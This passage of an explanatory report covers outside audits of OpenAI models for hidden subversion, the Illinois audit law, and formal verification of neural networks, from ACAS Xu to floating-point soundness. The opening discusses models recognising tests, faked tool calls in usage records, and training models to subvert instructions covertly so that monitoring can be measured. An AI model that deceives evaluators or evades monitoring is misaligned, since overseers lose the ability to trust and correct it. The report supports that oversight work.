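Each claim is narrower than "the model would not subvert its developers", and each needs different evidence. Apollo could refute the first by finding training examples that rewarded subversion, but confirming it would mean searching far more data than anyone can read. Tests provide evidence about the second, though models may recognise that they are being tested. The third is valuable because it relies on records of real use, which avoid much of that problem, but the faked tool calls at OpenAI show that records may be wrong. Apollo could test the fourth by training models to subvert their instructions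 covertly and measuring how often OpenAI's monitoring detects it, much as AuditBench measured auditors.

If all four claims were true, they would support one another, because a model that avoided subversion only when it recognised a test should leave traces of subversion in internal use. They would still not rule out a disposition that no test or internal task had yet triggered.

A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers will then know about the gap, but OpenAI can still decide whether an employee's account appears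 if Apollo can't establish it independently.

The other three agreements cover narrower subjects. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will apply interpretability to training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings. All of this concerns models' behaviour or how to test it, and thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

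Critics say this is not the access Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

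The restriction on conversations seems more serious for an audit of hidden behaviour. An assessor can request a document only after learning that it might exist, and employees are most likely to mention an incident that nobody thought to include in the scope. Employees may hesitate to talk if their employer has to know about the conversation first.

### Audits required by law

All these arrangements are voluntary. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, under SB 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess the internal controls meant to ensure it.

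The audited company therefore still chooses its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. The law limits this choice by requiring that auditors be competent and screened for conflicts of interest, and it also regulates publication of the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to developers of frontier models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins note, and the maximum penalties they list, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for companies of this size.

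Auditors can judge whether a developer complies with regulations more confidently than they can judge a model's goals. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. An auditor can check whether these documents exist and whether the company's controls work as described. A developer that followed all the required procedures could pass even if its model had a hidden objective.

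The two kinds of audit can still support each other. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists third-party evaluations and the risks of using models internally among the subjects a developer's framework must cover. If a developer promised in its framework to let outsiders search each new model for hidden objectives, a compliance auditor could report that nobody had done the search or that the developer had withheld the promised access.

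## Proofs about small networks: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

A formal proof about a model covers every input in a stated set, whereas auditors can examine only a sample of the model's behaviour. The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid a collision.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of the drone and a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and outputs one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning the drone can stay on course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees. The developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks to replace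 the table, and these take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of an early prototype of these networks.

### Properties that an engineer can write down

The prototype consists of 45 networks. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) determine which network the system uses. That network takes five inputs:

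- the distance ρ to the intruder, in feet,
- the direction θ of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading,
- the intruder's heading ψ, relative to the drone's heading, and
- the speeds of the drone and the intruder, v_own and v_int, in feet per second.

Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and computes a score for each piece of advice. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

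All five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a situation by giving a range for each. If an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, for example, the network should never output "clear of conflict". In the general form "for every x in D, P(f(x))", Katz and colleagues define D as all inputs with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

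The angles are in radians, so a ψ of about 3.14 means that the two aircraft have opposite headings. P is the inequality

min(s_weak left, s_strong left, s_weak right, s_strong right) < s_clear,

where each s is a score. By contrast, nobody has such a definition for Bollig's pictures of dogs. The lookup table helped too, because it gave the engineers something to compare the networks with.

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left inputs between those encounters untested. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four on many networks and six on one network each.

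| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
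| 5–10. Six properties of single networks | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to result from a fault in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so if the drone has just been turning, they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this acceptable. Property 8 exposed a real fault. When the drone is well separated vertically from the intruder and has just been advised "weak left", the network should output "clear" or "weak left" again. The verifier found an input for which it outputs something else, contrary to the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

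Property 1 requires only that the score for "clear" be below 1,500. This doesn't establish that the network outputs "clear", because the network outputs the advisory with the lowest score, and another advisory may score lower still.

### How a verifier proves a bound

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show the method. Let

y = 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

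and suppose that someone wants to prove that y is always above 0. The simplest approach is to compute a range for each part of the network and combine the ranges. Here relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does relu(−x). Therefore y lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. This interval contains negative numbers, so the proof fails, although the property is true.

The calculation fails because it treats the two units as independent. They can't both equal 1, since x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The verifier can account for this by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then relu(−x) is 0 and relu(x) is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, then relu(x) is 0 and relu(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover every x, which proves the property.

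In this case, the verifier can avoid the split by using tighter bounds. Between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(x) lies on or below the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Similarly, relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out and relu(x) + relu(−x) is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. Linear bounds like these include information about how the units depend on the input, which plain intervals leave out.

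For a larger network, the verifier passes bounds from layer to layer, and the bounds get looser with each layer. They may show that a unit's input is always positive, so the unit passes it on unchanged, or always negative, so the unit outputs 0. If some units remain undecided, the verifier can pick one, consider the positive and negative cases separately, and recompute the bounds in each. Once every unit is decided, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can settle the question exactly.

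With n undecided units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. Verifiers are useful only because they rarely have to check more than a tiny fraction of these cases. One split often tightens the bounds enough to decide many other units, and the verifier can stop splitting a case once the bounds prove the property for it.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, also delays splitting. It searches for a counterexample by extending the simplex method, a widely used linear programming algorithm. In the small network above, write a for relu(x) and b for relu(−x). A counterexample needs a + b ≥ 1.5. Reluplex may start with values that meet this condition but don't match x, such as a = 1 and b = 0.5, and then attempt to repair them. Setting x = 1 makes a correct but b wrong, while setting x = −0.5 does the reverse. After five repairs of the same unit,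 Reluplex splits on it. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and a can't exceed 1, so the sum never reaches 1.5. The same happens if x is at most 0, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

The researchers compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The best of the others solved three and timed out whenever it had to split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to decide the rest. Property 3 took an average of 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network. But one property checked on a single network, that it outputs "clear" whenever the intruder is far enough away, took 50 hours.

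Reluplex does its arithmetic with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Why some networks will defeat any known verifier

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

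Checking a solution is easy here, because one can run the network on the proposed input. To show that finding one is hard, the researchers translated a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find values for the letters that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not C" is 1 − C, and a single ReLU unit can compute whether at least one of three terms is true:

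1 − relu(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three terms are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU unit outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network adds the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A few more units force each input to be close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

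This result means that developers of verifiers can't expect to find a method that always works in reasonable time, however good their engineering. But it concerns the worst case, and networks trained to steer drones don't encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't predict how long a proof about a particular network will take.

### Robustness, and the size of the region

For networks without physically meaningful inputs, the usual property to verify is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the output. Katz and colleagues also tested this on one ACAS Xu network, around five arbitrary inputs and for five distances δ. At one input, the verifier proved that changing each number by up to 0.025 never changes the advice, and found a change of at most 0.05 that does. At another, it proved robustness for every distance tested, but the time rose from 6 seconds for δ = 0.01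 to about four hours for δ = 0.1, because a larger region leaves more units undecided.

One can also state robustness for all inputs by placing two copies of the network side by side and requiring similar outputs whenever their inputs are close. This doubles the number of ReLU units and removes the restriction to a small region, and the researchers could verify this property only for small networks.

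### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

Property 3 guarantees that the network won't output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. At the lowest speeds it covers, the aircraft close at 980 + 960 = 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. Even if the drone begins a strong turn immediately, by then it will have turned less than 3 degrees and moved about 22 feet to the side, less than the wingspan of a small business jet. If the two aircraft are at the same height and on a collision course, their safety depends on the advice the drone received earlier, which property 3 does not cover.

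The property also permits any turn. A system that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" would satisfy it at every step while the drone flew almost straight ahead. To rule this out, one has to consider the advice and the motion together. Let s_t be the positions, headings and speeds at step t, and a_t the advice. Then

a_t = the advice with the lowest score in state s_t, and s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t),

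where F describes how the aircraft move. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the advice changes the drone's position, which changes the next inputs. In ACAS Xu the advice also selects the network that the system uses next. The safety property is that for every starting state in some set, and at every later step, the aircraft stay a minimum distance apart. Proving it requires a mathematical description of F, and a verifier that only analyses the networks doesn't have one.

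Katz and colleagues left proving that the drone avoids collisions to future work. They suggested combining their method with one that other researchers had used to find regions where a controller based on a lookup table cannot cause a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) later analysed the closed loop for the early prototype networks and reported unsafe encounters. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which concern single decisions. How much weight to give any closed-loop result, whether a proof of safety or a collision, depends on the assumptions made about the sensors, how quickly the drone follows the advice, and how the intruder flies.

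Following every possible flight step by step takes a lot of computation, because the bounds loosen at each step. An alternative is to look for a safety certificate, a function V of the state with two properties. Every state with V(s) ≤ 0 must be safe, and a single step from any such state must lead to another state with V(s) ≤ 0. If both hold, a system that starts with V(s) ≤ 0 stays safe at every later step. Both properties concern at most one step, so an ordinary verifier can check them once somebody has built the step function F into the network.

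Verifiers can now do this for small control systems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers that included 12 such tasks, with two to six numbers describing the state. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six. Two verifiers settled all 80 tasks in a related set about whether a controller keeps a quadrotor drone stable. In those 80 tasks, F was itself a small neural network, trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. The proofs are therefore about the approximation, and someone has to show separately that it is close enough to a real drone.

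### Where the field stands in 2026

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. In each task, a verifier must prove within a time limit that a given network has a given property, or find a counterexample. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics chips. It solved 3,164 tasks, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182, so the network lacked the property in more than a third of the solved tasks.

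ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, now with 186 tasks and a 116-second limit on each. Three tools solved all of them, including the property that had timed out in 2017. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 tasks. The hardware is also better, so not all of this improvement comes from the methods.

The results of α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks show how much difficulty varies.

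| Benchmark | Weights per network | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
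| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall rate of 94 per cent depends partly on the mix of tasks. Nearly a third of the tasks come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are tiny. Without that benchmark, the winner's rate is 91 per cent.

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million weights, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The same verifier left more than a third of the tasks unsolved for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, while others let every pixel change. When few inputs can vary, the bounds immediately settle whether most units are active or inactive. Transformers, the type of network that language models also use, contain operations that are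 harder to bound than ReLU. The competition's transformers are also much simpler than those in use, with fewer layers and a substitute for one standard component, and they classify only about 60 per cent of test pictures correctly.

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness or a similar property, such as whether a classification stays the same when the camera moves very slightly. Other benchmarks, like the original ACAS Xu properties, come from particular applications. One tests whether a network's predictions of power flows in an electricity grid satisfy the physical constraints to within a given tolerance. Another tests whether a network's estimate of the remaining life of an aircraft component moves in the right direction when the sensor readings change.

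A new set of 50 ACAS Xu tasks tests monotonicity, the property that an output only ever moves in one direction as an input rises. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues have not yet described which inputs and outputs the tasks involve, so it isn't clear whether any of these failures would lead to bad advice.

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved also lowers its accuracy. For one benchmark, Kaulen used the best current training methods to produce image classifiers that are easier to verify. The more accurate of his two standard-width networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, classified 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66 per cent of them when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified 57.2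 per cent correctly, and robustness was proved for 35.5 per cent. The proofs cover only these barely visible changes, and not changes such as rotating the picture or photographing the object in the rain.

### How the competition treats wrong answers

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. This discourages guessing, but a tool that guessed would still gain points on average if fewer than one in 16 of its guesses were wrong. Someone certifying an aircraft would want a far lower error rate.

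Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with penalties in the main track. The penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of proof. One unfinished tool received 955, and a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples contributed to most of them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

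A tool with a clean record may still have made false claims of proof, because the organisers don't know the right answer for most tasks and count a claim of proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and optimisation. Its developer describes its claims of proof as unsound, yet it received credit for 204 of them. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the winner claimed 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its ten penalties elsewhere are a reason for caution. A false claim on this benchmark would be hard to expose, because its designers had removed the pictures for which they could easily find a counterexample.

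Two benchmarks address this problem. The first consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and the organisers know the answers in advance. Four tools got all 100 right, while a deliberately simple entry received 14 penalties. The second contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods tend to miss them. It accounted for the winner's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's.

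The competition has grown since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks under the same scoring, and α,β-CROWN won then too. The share of tasks solved is hard to compare between years because the benchmarks change, so the organisers are considering a fixed set for 2027. In the longer term, they want each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that a claim of proof would no longer be accepted just because nobody had found a counterexample.

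## When the proved network and the running network differ

The proofs about ACAS Xu concern a function f that adds and multiplies real numbers exactly. A computer running the network keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after most operations, so it computes a slightly different function. A proof about f is evidence about a drone only if this difference can't affect the proved property.

### Sums that depend on the machine

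Networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Single precision has 24 significant binary digits and double precision has 53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use short sums to illustrate the consequences. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and the machine rounds it back to 2²⁴. In double precision the same sum equals 1. Double precision has the same problem at 2⁵³, where the answer depends on the order of the operations:

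(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Each layer of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of the additions often varies. A graphics chip divides a long sum among units that work in parallel, and software may merge several operations into one. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking floating-point results to within a tolerance, lists both, along with task scheduling, as reasons deployed networks can give varying results.

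A verifier is also a program, so its own calculations have rounding errors. Some verifiers allow for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Their bounds always contain the exact value of f, a property that Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness also requires the bounds to contain every output the network can produce in its deployment environment, meaning the hardware, libraries, number format and order of operations it runs with.

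The sums above show how a verifier can have theoretical soundness without practical soundness. Suppose it computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. Nothing needs rounding, so its interval contains only the exact answer, 1. A machine that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ instead returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the machine's order, it would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2, and its final interval, from 0 to 2, would have contained 0. Careful interval bounds therefore cover the running network if the verifier knows the number format and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds may not cover the network if the order is unknown. Trying every order is impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers.

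### Networks built to exploit the gap

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They built these versions to behave normally in some environments and wrongly in others. All ten configurations wrongly approved a version that reacts to the number format and another that reacts to the order of operations. Six wrongly approved a second order-sensitive version, and none approved a third.

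A dishonest developer could have such a network verified and then run it on a machine where it misbehaves. However, one of the two networks that misled every configuration never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried, because its fault appears only with an order of operations that none of those environments used. A customer who knew that the network would run only in one of those environments would have had little to fear from it.

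### Networks that nobody tampered with

For ordinary networks, the best recent evidence comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray examined a certifier, a program that checks the robustness of one classification at a time. It first computes a limit L on how fast the top score's lead over another score can change as the input changes. If m(x) is the lead for a picture x, and

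m(x) > L × ε for every other label,

then no change of size ε or less can alter the classification. The certifier comes from Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They proved that its code is correct, and it calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic never rounds.

Murray used three networks, which classify MNIST digits, pictures of clothing, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each test picture that the certifier had approved, a search program looked for another picture within the usual distance (0.3, 0.25 or 0.141, depending on the network) that the running network would classify differently, and found none. A different search found false certificates for specially chosen inputs, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. When the same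 networks ran in a 16-bit format, these distances rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

Rounding did so little harm because most of the certificates held with a margin. The proof about Bollig's second network also leaves a margin, since the network's error on inputs between 0 and 10 is at most 0.853 and the property allows 1. Rounding in single precision changes the output by far less than the difference of 0.147.

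Some properties have no margin for rounding error. The function x / (1 + |x|), called SoftSign, never decreases as x rises. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in single precision its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.0000029. A proof that an output never decreases can therefore be true of the network in exact arithmetic but false of the running program. Verifiers that find the exact edge of the region where a network is robust also have no margin for rounding error near that edge. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs there that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

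Murray then altered the weights of the three networks to make their rounding errors much larger, about a million times larger for the MNIST digit network. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The networks had barely changed in exact arithmetic, so the certifier kept certifying images as before. But at least 24 of the certificates issued for digits (0.25 per cent), 204 for clothing (2.5 per cent) and 370 for photographs (7.9 per cent) were now false at the usual distances.

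So rounding looks like a minor problem for single-precision networks whose weights come from an honest source, at least for properties that hold by some margin. It is a serious problem when the developer might be dishonest. These experiments also do not show how much rounding matters for large commercial models, which often run in 16-bit or 8-bit formats.

### Certifying the rounded network

Murray's remedy is to subtract the worst possible rounding error from the lead. The new certifier approves a picture only if, for every other label,

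m̂(x) − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the lead the running network computes, E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at any input within ε of x.

These limits depend on a standard result about sums. If a machine adds n products, its relative rounding error is at most

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

measured against the sum of the products' absolute values. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the error in a sum over all of them is at most about 0.02 per cent. The result holds for any order of addition, which means the certificate doesn't depend on the order the machine uses. (Murray's computer-checked version of the proof covers only adding the products one after another.) In the 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit for 3,072 products is about 350 per cent, which is useless. The certifier approves nothing in that format.

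The table gives the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and the certifier approves. For the last column, an extra run in double precision measures how large the numbers inside the network become, which tightens the limits.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
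| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Particle physics data | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

Allowing for rounding causes little loss except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures contain larger inputs relative to ε, so the possible rounding error takes up more of the lead. The size of the network isn't the cause, because a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point. Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

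The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. On the altered networks it approved nothing at the usual distances, so it is safe but doesn't show which images are vulnerable. A computer has checked the method's proofs, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. It handles only simple ReLU networks, and the theory doesn't yet cover merged operations or chip-specific routines, which are among the main causes of variation in large deployments.

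### Errors in the verifier

One could also analyse the program that runs the network, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers do this for other kinds of code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single functions such as SoftSign to networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, the wrong verdict on 3 per cent, and no verdict on the rest, so about one definite verdict in five was wrong. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms and 10 classified an unsafe program as safe.

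Programs that certify neural networks have faults too. Tobler and colleagues found three in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, two of them ordinary bugs and one caused by rounding. They built a network that triggered one of the bugs, and the certifier reported that the network classified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly and robustly. For 8,682 of the certified pictures, the researchers found a change within the certified distance that altered the classification.

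They then wrote their own certifier and proved its code correct, which rules out bugs of this kind. That certifier later issued false certificates for Murray's altered networks. The proof of its code was valid, but it applied to networks that run in exact arithmetic.

Faults in verifiers are easier to find using test cases whose answers are known in advance. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed such cases in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. In one design, the first layers turn every input in D into the same intermediate values, so the output can't change, however large and complicated the rest of the network is. The researchers ran five leading verifiers on 225 cases where the network was robust, and several verifiers reported false counterexamples. Many of these errors occurred when the network was only just robust, for example when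 ε was 99.9 per cent of the distance at which its classification first changes. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, one popular verifier reported proofs of robustness because of a bug in how it handled "either–or" conditions. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

Borderline cases also led VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, to change its rules. Suppose one tool proves that an output always stays above 0, and another submits an input for which the output is 0.00005. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so both tools could be right. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rule, which requires a counterexample's input to lie exactly within D. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes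 any other tool's claim of proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools' claims of proof are not refuted.

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the organisers' program also rounds and a close case might give a different result on another machine. In principle, a tool could still lose 150 points for a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic, if rounding in the organisers' run creates a violation.

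### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

A modern verifier is large and changes often, so proving its code correct would be close to impossible. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes an alternative that developers of other automated provers already use. The verifier writes out its proof and a much smaller proof checker goes through it step by step, so only the checker has to be trustworthy.

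The two-unit network from the ACAS Xu discussion, y = 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x), shows what such a proof contains. With a for relu(x) and b for relu(−x), as before, a counterexample to "y is above 0" in which x is at least 0 would have to satisfy four conditions at once:

a = x, b = 0, x ≤ 1 and a + b ≥ 1.5.

The proof supplies a multiplier for each condition, in this case 1 or −1. When the checker multiplies the conditions by these numbers and adds them, the variables cancel, leaving 1.5 ≤ 1. That is false, so no such counterexample exists. The checker does the same for negative x and confirms that the two cases together cover every x. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions is contradictory.

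The verifier has to find the multipliers, which may take a long search. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, and the time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). The checker can use exact fractions, so it catches errors that rounding caused in the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out that the verifier's solver then doesn't have to be trusted.

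The main drawback is the size of the proofs, which need an entry for every case the verifier checked, plus the intermediate results it used. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. Compared with an earlier way of producing proofs, the method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent across the paper's benchmarks, but it made the verifier 7 to 20 per cent slower. If a verifier has to check millions of cases, the proof will still be long.

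The checker can have bugs too. Komendantskaya reports that the first checker for neural networks was an ordinary C++ program with no guarantee of correctness. Other researchers then wrote one in Imandra, which supports exact arithmetic and lets programmers run the same code they prove correct.

But even a perfect checker confirms only that the listed conditions contradict each other. Someone must still check that they correctly describe the network and the property. The conditions describe a network that runs in exact arithmetic, so the checker would accept a valid proof that one of Murray's altered networks is robust around a certain picture, even though the running network is not robust there.

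### Binding a proof to a running system

Suppose an aviation authority has a checked proof that a collision-avoidance network has a property P for a set of inputs D. The authority still has to find out whether the drones in the air run that network. For that comparison, the record of the proof should contain the hash H of the weights and a description of the environment E for which the proof holds, along with D and P.

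A drone whose computer has a TEE could then send a hardware attestation that includes a measurement of its software and the hash of the weights it loaded. The authority checks that the hash equals H and that the measurement equals a reference value for software it knows to match E. If both checks pass, the proof applies to the program that the drone is running. This assumes that the attestation is genuine, but the drone's owner has physical access to the chip and may be able to forge one.

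The description of E matters as much as H. One of Szász and colleagues' networks would have the same weights, and so a matching H, on every machine, but it would behave properly on only some of them. Szász and colleagues start from the premise that a verifier can be practically sound only under stated assumptions about deployment. An attestation can supply evidence for some of those assumptions, such as the number format and the library versions.

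Attestation can also help when the weights are secret. A proof's conditions contain the weights, so the authority would see them if it ran the proof checker itself. The developer could instead run a published checker in a TEE, which would sign H, D, P and the verdict, much as PAL\*M signs a benchmark score together with the hash of the weights. The authority would then rely on the hardware to establish both that the checker ran and that the drone uses the same weights.

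The running network can differ from the proved one even if every hash matches. A measurement identifies a program, but a parallel chip running that program may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can then change the total. The proof could allow for every order, as Murray's certificates do for simple networks. The developer could instead use software that fixes the order, although *TAO* notes that this takes engineering work and slows the network down. A proof about a whole-number version of the network, like Sable's, would also avoid the problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order.

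Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, can also introduce differences. A compiler may rearrange or merge operations to make the program run faster, and it may have bugs. The measurement covers the compiled program, so the authority knows exactly which instructions the drone has, but someone must still show that those instructions carry out the operations the proof assumed.

Other code connects the network to the rest of the machine. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car whose network sets its acceleration based on its distance and speed relative to the car in front. The network works with numbers between −1 and 1, so the car's software has to scale the sensor readings first and convert the network's output afterwards. A safety proof for the car needs three parts: one about the network, one about the network together with these conversions, and one about the whole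 program and the car's motion. An error in the scaling could make the car unsafe even though the proof about the network would still be valid.

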